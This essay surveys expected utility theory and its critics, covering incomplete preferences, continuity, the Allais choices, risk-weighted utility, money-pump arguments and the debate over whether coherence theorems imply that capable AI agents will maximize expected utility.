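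Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, showed that this way of describing preferences is fully general. A 2002 text with the same title, Manolo (2002), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, sets out the theorem and its proof. If the outcomes form a compact set, which includes every finite set, a person's preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a slightly strengthened continuity axiom if and only if there is a set of utility functions that represents them by unanimous agreement:

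An agent weakly prefers lottery L to lottery M if and only if the expected utility of L is at least that of M for every utility function in the set.

When completeness also holds, no two functions in the set rank a pair of lotteries in opposite orders, and the result is the ordinary theorem. The set is unique in roughly the way a single function is. Rescaling any function in it, adding a constant to one, or including a weighted sum of the functions already there does not change the preferences.

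Aumann had looked for a single function that respects the preferences a person does have. The sum in the last column of the table is such a function. Whenever she prefers one lottery to another, the preferred lottery has the higher average sum. But the sum is also higher for law with the raise than for music, though she doesn't prefer it. As Manolo notes, one can't recover her preferences from such a function, since it doesn't show where she is undecided. In a correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1964) reported that one of his theorems was false as stated, though true when a finite number of functions defines the preferences, as here.

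### Whether choosing settles the matter

An economist may reply that the woman has to join a law firm, join an orchestra or stay at home, and that whatever she does reveals what she preferred.

Someone who has to choose can do so without a preference, and a pattern of choices can show that she did. Suppose she would take either law or music when those are the only options, and we then add law with a raise. If she had been indifferent between law and music, she would now take only law with the raise. If she had no preference between them, she would take either music or law with the raise, but not law without it. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue along these lines against the common belief that the preferences revealed by choices must be complete. They weaken the usual consistency condition on choices and use the weaker condition to build a theory of choice with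 and without risk.

The theory still needs a rule for which choices are permissible when the utility functions disagree. Suppose someone offers the woman a job running an orchestra's office, which scores 7 for security and 6 for fulfilment. Law scores higher than this job for security and music scores higher for fulfilment, but neither scores higher on both. Aumann suggested that she may choose any option as long as she doesn't prefer another available one, so she may take the office job. Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, which permits an option only if it comes first on at least one of the functions, and this rules out the office job. Levi's rule looks better if she can toss a coin to decide between law and music, because an even chance of each averages 8 for security and 7 for fulfilment, and she prefers that to the office job.

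The more serious reply is that a person with gaps in her preferences may make a series of individually permissible choices that leaves her with something worse than she could have had. This exploitation argument depends on assumptions about how she handles a series of choices.

### Socks and survival

Suppose someone prefers green socks to red ones, and would much rather have either than die. Continuity implies that there is some probability p at which she is indifferent between getting red socks for certain and taking a gamble that gives her green socks with probability p and kills her otherwise. Since she strictly prefers green socks to red, p must be less than one. She must therefore accept some risk of death, perhaps one in a trillion, to get green socks instead of red.

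*VNM expected utility theory*, whose example uses immortality instead of survival, denies that a rational person has to accept such a trade and calls the continuity axiom the theory's biggest shortcoming. The usual defence is that people make these trades constantly. Someone who crosses a busy road to reach the shop with the green socks accepts a small risk of death for them, and nobody thinks her foolish. The axiom also doesn't say how small the risk must be, so she would violate it only by refusing every such risk, even one chance in a number with a million digits.

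Some other strong preferences are consistent with continuity, though they are easily mistaken for violations. *VNM expected utility theory* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, who wrote that there is no finite N for which he would prefer an 80.0001 per cent chance of living N years to an 80 per cent chance of living forever together with a 0.0001 per cent chance of an enormously long life. The post suggests that he may rank immortality on a separate scale, above all finite lives. But a single utility scale can represent this preference. Suppose death has a utility of 0, the utility of finite lives rises towards 1 without reaching it, and living forever has a utility of 2. The first gamble is then worth at most 0.800001 and the second at least 1.6. Someone can consistently think that no finite life is as good as immortality and still give up some small chance of immortality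 for other things. They would violate continuity only if they refused to give up any chance of it, however small.

### Hausner's ranked utilities

In work for the RAND Corporation in 1952, Melvin Hausner developed the theory without the continuity axiom. In place of a single number, each outcome gets a list of numbers in order of priority. Each position in the list is averaged separately, and the lottery with the higher average in the first position is preferred. The second position matters only if the first averages are exactly equal, and so on down the list. Mathematicians call this order lexicographic because dictionaries sort words the same way.

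The shopper who cares about apples above all else, whose preferences have no ordinary utility function, fits this description. We can score an apple (1, 0), a banana (0, 1) and a cherry (0, 0). A 1 per cent chance of an apple and otherwise a cherry averages (0.01, 0), which beats a guaranteed banana because 0.01 is greater than 0. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states Hausner's theorem that preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if some list of this kind represents them. Continuity's only role in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is therefore to reduce the list to one number.

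Shakerinava and colleagues extended the theorem to sequential decision problems, in which an agent makes one choice after another and collects a reward at each step. Their motive was AI safety, where a designer may want an agent to put avoiding a disaster above everything else. They added an axiom that past events do not affect preferences about the future. They then derived a rule in which rewards and utilities are lists of numbers, and the utility of a sequence of events is the reward from the first event plus the weighted utility of the rest.

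In the simplest case there is one infinitely bad outcome, and any chance of it, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe one. The list then needs only two numbers, the probability of avoiding the disaster and the expected reward, and the agent compares plans by the second only if they are equal on the first. In a four-step example, leaving certain squares of a grid carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster. From one starting square, the agent gives up a large reward on the right because the route to the left is safer. From another, where both routes are equally dangerous, it goes right and takes the reward.

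Shakerinava and colleagues also proved that if the agent discounts future rewards, such problems always have a best policy that depends only on the agent's current situation and never requires randomizing. The same is true of ordinary problems with a single reward. In a common alternative, the agent maximizes one quantity while keeping another below a fixed limit. The best policy may then need to randomize, because the limit leads to violations of independence as well as continuity.

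They concede that ranked objectives suit only cases where one objective can't be traded off against another, and that these may be uncommon. The grid makes such preferences look more workable than they are because its risks are exact and often equal, whereas outside the grid two plans hardly ever carry precisely the same risk of disaster. *VNM expected utility theory* concludes that when options seem tied on the first priority, Hausner's agents should usually keep thinking about that priority, so they would almost never get to minor choices such as which socks to wear. For this reason the post recommends ordinary utility as a good guide to "strong" preferences, those that matter on the scale of the most important things at stake.

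### Lotteries with infinitely many outcomes

Herstein and Milnor's version of the theorem covers an unlimited range of prizes. This answers the objection in *Three key problems with Von-Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theory* that the theory is very poorly suited to money because the standard proof needs a best and a worst outcome. Problems begin when a single lottery can have infinitely many prizes.

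In 1713 Nicolas Bernoulli described a game in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player gets 2ⁿ dollars. The expected payment is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + …, or 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, as Daniel Bernoulli proposed, the game's expected utility is finite. But if utility has no upper limit, one can replace the dollars with prizes whose utilities are 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the expected utility is again infinite.

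Assigning a game infinite expected utility conflicts with the axioms. Any mixture of the game and a bad outcome also has infinite expected utility, as long as the game's probability is above zero. No mixture can then be exactly as good as a modest outcome ranked between the two, so continuity fails. The player would also have to value the game above every prize it could give her.

She might try to give the game a finite value V. The axioms by themselves permit this, but with a strange consequence. Split the game into its first k prizes and a remainder, which she plays with probability 1/2ᵏ. The first k prizes contribute k in total, so

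V = k + (1/2ᵏ) × (the value of the remainder).

If k is larger than V, the remainder must have negative value, although every prize in it has a utility above 2ᵏ. We can rule this out by adding the condition that a lottery is at least as good as an outcome x if everything it might yield is at least as good as x. Then V cannot be finite. So if a person's preferences satisfy the four axioms and this condition over all lotteries with a countable infinity of outcomes, her utility must have an upper limit. A similar argument about worse and worse outcomes shows that it must also have a lower limit.

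One can avoid this conclusion by considering only lotteries with finitely many outcomes, or only those whose expected utility is finite. Unbounded utility then satisfies every axiom. Bounded utility has its own drawback. If the upper limit is 1 and a bad outcome has utility 0, someone who already has something worth 0.99 must refuse any gamble with a 2 per cent risk of the bad outcome, whatever the prize, because the gamble is worth at most 0.98.

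Other theorists have changed the formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of Bernoulli's game that pays one dollar more for every possible outcome. This version is plainly better, but if utility rises in step with money, both games have infinite expected utility, so the formula cannot rank them. Mark Colyvan's rule takes the difference between two options in each possible case and averages the differences, so it ranks the better game one dollar higher. Another proposal is to treat extremely small probabilities as zero, which makes the value of Bernoulli's game finite but ignores some real possibilities.

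### The Allais choices

Independence has attracted more criticism than the other axioms, largely because of two choices that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Both involve drawing one ticket from a hundred, with these prizes.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
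| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Most people prefer A, a certain $1 million, to B, because B carries a risk of winning nothing. Most also prefer D, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, to C, an 11 per cent chance of $1 million.

No utility function allows both preferences. Let u(0), u(1) and u(5) be the utilities of the three prizes. If A is better than B, then

u(1) > 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0),

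and subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides gives

0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

If D is better than C, then

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides gives

0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1),

which is the opposite. The table shows where independence fails. On tickets 1 to 11, A is the same as C and B is the same as D. The pairs differ only on tickets 12 to 100, where both members of each pair give the same prize.

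Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested smaller sums in *Prospect Theory* (1979). They asked 72 Israeli students and university staff to imagine choosing between 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain and a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The median Israeli family then earned about 3,000 pounds a month. Most respondents (82 per cent) chose the certain sum. Kahneman and Tversky then removed the 66 per cent chance of 2,400 from both options, which left a 34 per cent chance of 2,400 against a 33 per cent chance of 2,500. This time, 83 per cent chose the chance of 2,500. Sixty-one per cent made both majority choices, which together violate independence.

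Later respondents showed the same pattern. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put the 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and replicated the original result for 94 per cent of the items, though often with smaller effects. The Allais pattern, however, depends on how experimenters set up the choices. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reviewed 81 experiments and called it fragile, since it was more likely with large hypothetical sums and reversed in some designs. These experiments are good evidence that expected utility describes people badly, but they can't show that people who violate independence are making no mistake.

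### Buchak's risk-weighted utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks that many people who violate independence are rational. Two people might each prefer one cup of coffee to a coin toss between no coffee and two cups. One of them can't tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy it as much as the first but is unwilling to risk having none. Under expected utility theory, both preferences have to mean that a second cup is worth less to that person than the first. Buchak thinks the two people value coffee differently, and that the one who would enjoy both cups has an attitude to risk that is separate from how much they value each cup.

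Explaining all caution about money by saying that each extra dollar is worth less than the last also has odd results. Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that an expected utility maximizer who would, at every level of wealth, refuse a 50-50 bet to lose $100 or gain $110 must also refuse a 50-50 bet to lose $1,000 or gain a larger sum, however large the possible gain.

Buchak adds a risk function r, which turns probabilities into weights. A gamble's value is the utility of its worst outcome plus each step up in utility to the next better outcome, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², uncertain improvements count for less than they do in expected utility, especially when they are unlikely, so the person is cautious.

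Take r(p) = p² and give $0, $1 million and $5 million the utilities 0, 1 and 2. Gamble B pays nothing at worst. There is a 0.99 probability of getting at least $1 million, which is an improvement of 1, and a 0.10 probability of getting $5 million, which is a further improvement of 1. Its value is

0 + 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901.

A is worth 1, so she takes the certain million. C is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 and D is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02, so she takes D. These are the two popular Allais choices. An expected utility maximizer with the same utilities would choose B over A, since B averages 1.09.

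Buchak's theory keeps a restricted form of independence, which applies only to gambles whose outcomes put the possible events in the same order from worst to best. The theory still limits preferences, but less strictly than von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Others explain the Allais choices within expected utility theory by counting "nothing, after passing up a guaranteed million" as a worse outcome than simply getting nothing.

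### Garrabrant's case for randomizing

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant rejects independence for another reason, which he illustrates with a married couple making a joint decision. Alice wants to live in Atlanta, which is worth 0.6 to her and 0.1 to Bob. Bob wants to live in Boston, which is worth 0.4 to him and 0.3 to Alice. Garrabrant proposes calculating each person's expected utility from a lottery and then combining the two with a geometric mean, an approach he calls geometric rationality. If Alice and Bob count equally, this means choosing the lottery with the highest product of their expected utilities. Boston scores 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 and Atlanta 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so they choose Boston.

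Now suppose Bob may get a job in California, which is worth 0.3 to Alice and 1 to Bob. The chance of an offer is 80 per cent, and they have to choose a fallback city in case it doesn't come. If the fallback is Atlanta, Alice's expected utility is 0.36 and Bob's is 0.82, with a product of about 0.295. If it is Boston, their expected utilities are 0.30 and 0.88, with a product of 0.264. They therefore choose Atlanta. Adding the same chance of California to both options has reversed their preference, which independence forbids. They reason that Alice should get the city she prefers if there is no offer, because Bob does so well if there is one.

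The couple can also strictly prefer a gamble to each of its possible results. Suppose California is not an option and they roll a die, going to Atlanta on a six and to Boston otherwise. Each of them then has an expected utility of 0.35, and the product is 0.1225, slightly more than Boston's 0.12. Nobody who satisfies the axioms can have such a preference, because a gamble's expected utility is an average of the utilities of its results and so cannot be higher than the highest of them.

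For a couple, this is an attractive way to be fair. Adding their utilities would also produce complete preferences, and would preserve independence, but the sum doesn't depend on how evenly the benefits are shared. Garrabrant thinks that a single person may treat her own competing desires in the same way. That is harder to accept, because Alice can complain of unfairness if Bob always gets his way, but it is not obvious that a person is being unfair if she always puts her desire for company ahead of her desire for quiet.

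### The defence of independence

The best argument for independence is a ticket-by-ticket comparison of the gambles in the Allais table. If the ticket drawn is one of 12 to 100, the choice between A and B makes no difference, and neither does the choice between C and D. If it is one of 1 to 11, choosing A over B means taking $1 million over a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million, and so does choosing C over D. Any reason to choose A over B is therefore also a reason to choose C over D. Savage said he made the popular choices himself at first, but changed his mind after setting out the prizes this way.

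Buchak can answer that the argument assumes what it has to prove. Someone who wants to be nearly sure of a good result cares about a feature of the whole gamble, which she can't see by looking at the tickets one at a time. A offers a certain million, whereas C will probably yield nothing, whatever she does, so a reason for wanting A need not carry over to C. This is a fair answer, and someone who really does value security in this way won't be persuaded by the table.

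However, her preferences can give her a reason to refuse free information. Suppose that before the woman with r(p) = p², who prefers A to B, makes her choice, someone offers to tell her whether the ticket is among the first eleven. If it isn't, she gets $1 million either way. If it is, B now gives her a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million, which she values at (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65. She values a certain million at only 1, so she will take B. Accepting the information therefore amounts to choosing B from the start, and she values B at 0.9901 and A at 1. She would rather not know, even though the information is free and she could ignore it. Someone who maximizes expected utility never has a reason of this kind to refuse free information. The cautious woman could resolve beforehand to take A whatever she hears, but if the ticket is among the first eleven, she will have to turn down a gamble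 she has come to prefer.

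## Money pumps and the case for obeying the axioms

The cautious woman who would rather not hear about her ticket violates independence. The theorem implies that no utility function fits her preferences, but not that she will lose anything by having them. An argument that rationality requires obeying the axioms therefore needs a further premise about what goes wrong for people who violate them. The usual premise is that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something one could have kept for free. A money pump is a series of trades that are each acceptable given the agent's preferences but together leave her worse off for certain. Money-pump arguments use such a series to show that the preferences themselves are at fault.

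The theorem allows preferences to change over time, so a trader's loss counts against her preferences only if they stayed the same while she traded. Someone who pays to swap an opera ticket for a ballet ticket, then changes her mind overnight and pays to swap back, may satisfy all four axioms on both days.

### Preferences that run in a circle

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference that one lump of sugar makes. When two cups taste the same to her, she prefers the one with less sugar, so she prefers one lump to two, and two lumps to three. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she has a sweet tooth, so she prefers three lumps to one.

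She has a cup with one lump, and a waiter offers her three trades at a cent each.

1. She swaps one lump for three.
2. She swaps three lumps for two.
3. She swaps two lumps for one.

She now has the cup she started with and is three cents poorer, and the waiter can begin again.

This pump works only on someone who treats each offer as the last. If she knows all three offers in advance, she can use backward induction, which means predicting her later choices and taking them into account now. If she ever holds two lumps, she will pay to go back to one. So if she swapped three lumps for two, she would end up with one lump again, three cents poorer. She would rather keep the three lumps, so she stops after the first trade, having paid one cent for a cup she prefers to her original one.

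Gustafsson rearranges the offers so that foresight no longer helps. The waiter first offers to go away for a cent. If she refuses, he offers to swap her one lump for two, for free. If she refuses that too, he makes a final offer to swap it for three. She would accept three lumps, since she prefers them to one. So when he offers two lumps, she is choosing between two and three, and would take two. When he asks for the cent, she is therefore choosing between paying it to keep one lump and refusing to pay but ending up with two. If she prefers one lump to two by more than a cent, she pays. She could have kept the cup and the cent by refusing every offer.

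Gustafsson's argument does not depend on predicting what she would do after a mistake, so it answers the objection that she would be offered three lumps only after choosing badly and might then choose badly again. Suppose she reached the offer of three lumps without making a mistake. She would accept them, so refusing two lumps would have been a mistake after all. Therefore, if she is still choosing well when the waiter offers two lumps, she takes them. But then refusing to pay the cent was a mistake, so the only sensible choice is to pay it at once.

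### A gap in preference

The woman who cannot choose between law and music can trade her way to a worse outcome even though her preferences are not cyclic. Suppose she has been offered the law job with the £500 raise. A recruiter offers to swap it for a career in music, and then to swap music for the law job without the raise. She has no preference between music and law, with or without the raise, so both swaps are acceptable to her. If she makes both, she ends up with the law job but loses the raise.

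Her preferences don't require her to do this. She could just as well stop at music and lose nothing. Gustafsson calls such a pump "non-forcing" and thinks it is a poor scheme for an exploiter, who may end up having only traded music for law.

### A change of mind partway through

The Allais choices lead to a money pump that does force a loss. The cautious woman prefers A, the certain $1 million, to B, but would switch to B if she learned that the ticket was one of the first eleven.

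Suppose she holds A. An exploiter plans to draw the ticket and tell her whether it is one of the first eleven. If it is, he will offer to swap her million for the ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million that B would then give her. Before the draw, he offers to cancel this plan if she pays him $5,000.

She predicts that she would accept the swap, so refusing to pay amounts to choosing B, which she values at 0.9901. If her utility rises in proportion to money up to $1 million, $995,000 for sure is worth 0.995 to her, so she pays. She could have kept the full million by refusing to pay and then refusing the swap.

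Other people who make the Allais choices would still take the certain million after learning that the ticket was one of the first eleven. The same method works on them if they start with D, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, which they prefer to C, an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. If the ticket is one of the first eleven, they will swap their chance of $5 million for a certain million, which leaves them with C overall. They will pay a little beforehand to prevent the swap.

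The pumps make different assumptions about the person who faces them.

| | Foresight | What past choices permit | Keeping to a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar, three trades | She treats each offer as the last. | Earlier trades have no bearing on the next. | She makes no plan. |
| Sugar, paying first | She knows the offers and predicts her choices. | Having refused two lumps, she may still take three. | She can't count on herself to refuse everything. |
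| Law and music | She may know both offers. | Having given up law with the raise, she may still take law without it. | She has no plan to stop at music, or drops it. |
| Allais choices | She knows the offers and predicts the swap. | Having refused to pay, she may still swap. | She can't count on herself to keep the million. |

Most people never meet anyone who would run a money pump on them, so Gustafsson also needs to explain why being vulnerable to one makes their preferences irrational. He assumes that if certain preferences would force someone to act irrationally in even one possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation. He thinks the likelihood of the situation doesn't matter, because being rational can't be a matter of luck.

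### Gustafsson's case for all four axioms

For the completeness axiom, Gustafsson builds a pump that doesn't depend on how the undecided woman happens to choose. She again starts with the law job with the £500 raise. A recruiter makes up to four offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one: the law job with a £490 raise, the law job with a £480 raise, music, and finally music at £10 a year less. If she refuses all four, she keeps the full raise.

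If she reaches the offer of worse-paid music, she might take it, since she has no preference between that and law. So when the recruiter offers music at full pay, she takes it, because refusing might leave her with the worse-paid music and could not get her anything she prefers to music at full pay. When he makes the earlier offer of a £480 raise, she might therefore either accept it or go on to music. Refusing the £490 raise before that might leave her with £480 and could not get her anything she prefers to £490, so she accepts £490, although she could have kept the full £500 by refusing every offer.

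This argument depends on a rule of caution, which forbids choosing a course that may turn out worse than an alternative, by your own preferences, and can't turn out better. Gustafsson derives the rule from further principles, including that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the person will actually do later.

For transitivity, Gustafsson has to deal with people whose preferences violate it without forming a strict cycle. Suppose the coffee drinker stops worrying about her health and cares only about taste. She is now indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, but prefers three lumps to one. Gustafsson offers her gambles on an event with three possible results, such as the roll of a die.

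| | Roll of 1 or 2 | Roll of 3 or 4 | Roll of 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| Second gamble | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |
| Third gamble | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |

The first gamble gives her a cup she likes just as much as the second gamble does on a roll of 1 to 4, and a better cup on a 5 or 6, so she should prefer the first. By the same reasoning, she should prefer the second gamble to the third, and the third to the first. Her preferences over the gambles form a cycle, so the waiter can charge her a cent to go away.

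Gustafsson's argument for independence relies only on the two Allais choices, not on what people would prefer after hearing about the ticket. Suppose someone will get B if a coin lands heads and C if it lands tails. After the toss, she would pay an exploiter to swap B for A, or C for D. But an even chance of B or C gives her a 5 per cent chance of $5 million, a 50 per cent chance of $1 million and a 45 per cent chance of nothing, and so does an even chance of A or D. If she expects to pay $100 after the toss, she expects to pay for chances she already has, so she will pay $50 beforehand to keep the exploiter away. The argument assumes that the same chances are better with a smaller deduction than with a larger one, which even a very cautious person can accept.

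Gustafsson has no true money pump against people who violate continuity. A buyer violates it if she would settle for red socks rather than accept any risk of death for green ones. Suppose she holds a gamble that gives her green socks, except for a one-in-a-trillion chance that it kills her. She will pay a penny to swap it for green socks with no risk. She would still pay the penny if the risk were one in a number with a million digits, so the price stays fixed while the reduction in risk shrinks towards zero. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, calls this quasi-exploitation, because there is no guaranteed loss. Gustafsson grants that avoiding it may be a less plausible requirement than avoiding a real pump, though he still finds the requirement compelling. But the buyer wants no risk of death at all, and she gets that for her penny.

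Some critics object that people whose preferences satisfy every axiom can still be money-pumped. Suppose a banker pays a customer a dollar each time she says yes, but if she never says no, he takes it all back and charges her a fee. Saying yes once more always seems better than stopping, but a customer who always says yes loses money. Gustafsson replies that if she foresaw herself saying yes forever, she would stop at once, so she can't be rationally required to say yes every time. He doesn't have a full account of when she should stop. Whenever she does, she passes up a larger sure gain, so he doesn't count that as a sign of irrationality, only paying for what one could have kept.

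If these arguments succeed, they give a reason to satisfy the axioms, which the theorem itself does not. But they depend heavily on completeness. The pumps for strict circles and outright reversals of preference work without it, but the arguments for the full transitivity and independence axioms rely on Gustafsson having already established completeness.

### Refusing to go below what one has declined

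The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks that people with gaps in their preferences can avoid every pump for completeness by never choosing an option when they prefer one they have already turned down. In the law and music pump, the woman may swap the law job with the raise for music, but then she won't swap music for law without the raise. In Gustafsson's four-offer pump, she won't take music at £10 less after refusing it at full pay, or the £480 raise after refusing £490. She ends up with music at full pay or law with the full raise, and pays nothing.

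The rule never makes her act against a preference, provided her strict preferences are transitive and she knows what offers are coming. Suppose the rule forbids music because she earlier declined something better, and her only other option is something she likes even less. Then everything still open to her is worse than what she declined. She would have foreseen this and not declined the better option. So whenever the rule forbids an option, she has another that she doesn't like less.

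Gustafsson doubts that reason could require people to keep to a plan as long as they don't prefer to depart from it. By the time the recruiter offers the worse-paid music, the woman has already turned down music at full pay and can't get it back. That loss is a sunk cost, and she has no preference between the remaining options, so it is hard to see what would be wrong with taking the worse-paid music.

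That is plausible as a claim about what reason requires at that moment, but she only needs to be allowed to follow the rule and to know that she will. Gustafsson thinks that she should accept the £490 raise even if she is certain how she would choose later, because his rule of caution applies whatever she expects. I think this is the weakest point of his case for completeness, because it is odd to tell someone to give up £10 a year to guard against a choice that she knows she won't make.

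Sami Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turns the idea into a formal rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent picks a plan that is still open to her and acceptable by her preferences, and that was not worse earlier on than another such plan. Petersen proves that agents with incomplete preferences who follow this rule never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, even when they are uncertain what will happen. Their preferences need not be transitive, as long as they contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. The result holds for agents who predict their own later choices. It also holds for agents who pick the best-looking plan afresh at each step, as long as the chances of events don't depend on what they plan to do afterwards.

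### Whether there are coherence theorems

Thornley criticized coherence arguments, which are common in writing on artificial intelligence. Their first premise is that there are "coherence theorems" showing that any agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to choose strategies that are worse for it than some other available strategy. The second premise is that very capable machines will not choose such strategies, and the conclusion is that these machines will act as expected utility maximizers.

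According to Thornley, no theorem shows that violating the axioms exposes an agent to avoidable losses. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and Savage's theorem show that an agent who satisfies certain axioms can be represented as maximizing expected utility, but neither is about losses. Dutch book arguments show that someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that lose money overall, but they constrain beliefs, not preferences. Gustafsson's arguments do link preferences to losses, but they rest on premises that one can reasonably deny, so their conclusions aren't theorems.

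John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that discussions of coherence give the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem too much attention. He doesn't consider it the main coherence result, and thinks it is debatable whether the theorem counts as one at all, because it takes probabilities as given. He considers Savage's theorem and the complete class theorem, which derive probabilities from behaviour, better examples.

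The complete class theorem concerns policies for acting on what one observes. Suppose the weather may be wet or dry, and each of a farmer's possible policies has a score for each case. Roughly, if no other policy does better than the farmer's in one case without doing worse in the other, then the farmer's policy has the highest average score for some probabilities of wet and dry. The theorem does therefore connect avoiding waste with maximizing expected utility, but Thornley points out that it assumes complete and transitive preferences. It requires a single score for each result, which a farmer who can't compare a good harvest with a free summer doesn't have.

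Wentworth doesn't claim that the known results settle the question. He notes that they assume the agent has no internal state that affects its choices and has resources, such as money or energy, that it would rather not waste. An idealized financial market wastes nothing but need not act like a single expected utility maximizer. He thinks the best evidence is that many different theorems reach similar conclusions, and he suspects that nobody has yet found the real coherence theorem. This is a reasonable basis for a research programme, but Wentworth thereby concedes Thornley's point about the existing theorems.

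### Whether gaps in preference tend to close

John Wentworth once thought incomplete preferences were harmless, but later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell argue that a system with incomplete preferences has a reason to complete them. Their example is two friends, John and David, who share a pizza and can each veto any change of topping.

| | John's utility | David's utility |
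|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

As a pair, John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. If they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes it. If they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it. They can therefore miss a way to trade mushroom for pepperoni, which both prefer.

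Wentworth and Lorell propose a contract. John stops vetoing some changes from mushroom to anchovy, and David stops vetoing some changes from anchovy to pepperoni, with the probabilities set so that they expect to eat anchovy as often as before. Suppose the contract turns ten mushroom pizzas into anchovy and ten anchovy pizzas into pepperoni over many evenings. David gains 20 from the first change and loses 10 from the second, while John loses 10 and gains 20, so each is 10 better off. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that such a system will tend to adopt contracts of this kind until its preferences are complete.

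Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as a sketch. The friends look ahead when they sign the contract but ignore the future when they trade, and the contract may fail if they disagree about which offers are likely. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objects that Wentworth and Lorell consider only a "myopic veto rule". Friends who knew that pepperoni was coming could accept anchovy to get the pepperoni, without completing their preferences.

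Petersen also denies that people who follow his rule gradually become ordinary expected utility maximizers. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking, we can predict which one it will reach, but either was acceptable when it set off. Unexpected offers are harder, because the rule may then force a choice between options that the agent can't compare. Petersen proves that this has a limit. If someone can rank law jobs, music jobs and teaching jobs within each kind but never across kinds, her choice will always stay open among at least three options.

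A commenter on Petersen's post replies that the rule merely completes the agent's preferences all at the start. The agent picks a plan and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences that fit it.

A mathematical result supports this reply. Suppose someone scores outcomes on several scales, knows the whole decision problem from the start and may randomize between plans. Then any plan that no other plan beats on every scale maximizes some weighted sum of the scales. An observer who saw only what she did in that one problem could therefore describe her as an expected utility maximizer. But he could not have worked out the weights from her preferences beforehand, because her preferences left them open. That openness matters if we are asking whether reason requires the woman to rank law against music, but much less if we only want to predict what she will do after she has joined the orchestra.

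### Hammond's decision trees and McClennen's resolute chooser

Peter Hammond defended independence in 1988 without using exploiters. He imposed two main conditions on how people behave in decision trees. The first, consistency in subtrees, is that someone who arrives partway through a tree chooses as she would if the rest of the tree were the whole problem. The second, which he called consequentialism, is that the results she may end up with depend only on which results are available, not on the shape of the tree.

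Independence follows from comparing two trees. In one, she chooses at the start between two mixtures, pL + (1 − p)N and pM + (1 − p)N. In the other, a chance event comes first. With probability p she then chooses between L and M, and otherwise she gets N. Both trees offer the same two mixtures, so by consequentialism she must end up with the same one in both. By consistency, when she chooses between L and M, she picks whichever she would pick if that choice were the whole tree. So she chooses L over M exactly when she chooses the mixture containing L over the one containing M, which is what independence requires.

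Hammond also derived a complete and transitive ordering from his conditions, and showed that behaviour satisfying them must maximize expected utility if it is continuous. Completeness follows easily here because the theory describes what people choose, and everyone has to choose something. Hammond uses consequentialism as a premise to derive independence, so nobody can cite his theorem as proof that rational agents must be consequentialists. People often attribute an argument in the opposite direction to von Neumann and Morgenstern.

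The cautious woman can reject either condition. If she has to decide before the draw, she chooses A. If she decides afterwards and follows her preferences at that point, she ends up with B, so the shape of the tree affects what she chooses. If she resolves beforehand to keep the million and does so, the shape of the tree no longer affects her choice, but she violates consistency in subtrees. Someone with the same preferences who faced the same choice without having made the resolution would take the ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million.

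In 1990 the philosopher Edward McClennen defended people who act on such resolutions. His resolute chooser picks the plan she likes best at the start and carries it out, even when she would otherwise prefer to abandon it. She escapes all the pumps, because she can resolve in advance to refuse the trades that make them work. If the coffee drinker resolves to refuse every offer, she keeps her cup and her cent, although her preferences are still cyclic.

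Gustafsson argues that no version of this strategy works. If the cautious woman keeps the million while preferring the gamble, she acts against her own preference, which he thinks is irrational because her preferences already reflect everything she cares about. If the resolution changes her preferences, she escapes the pump only by giving up the preferences McClennen wanted to defend. If it makes swapping impossible, she has used an option to bind herself that the original decision tree did not include. She might also try to escape by valuing her loyalty to the plan as part of the outcome, which raises the separate question of what an outcome may include.

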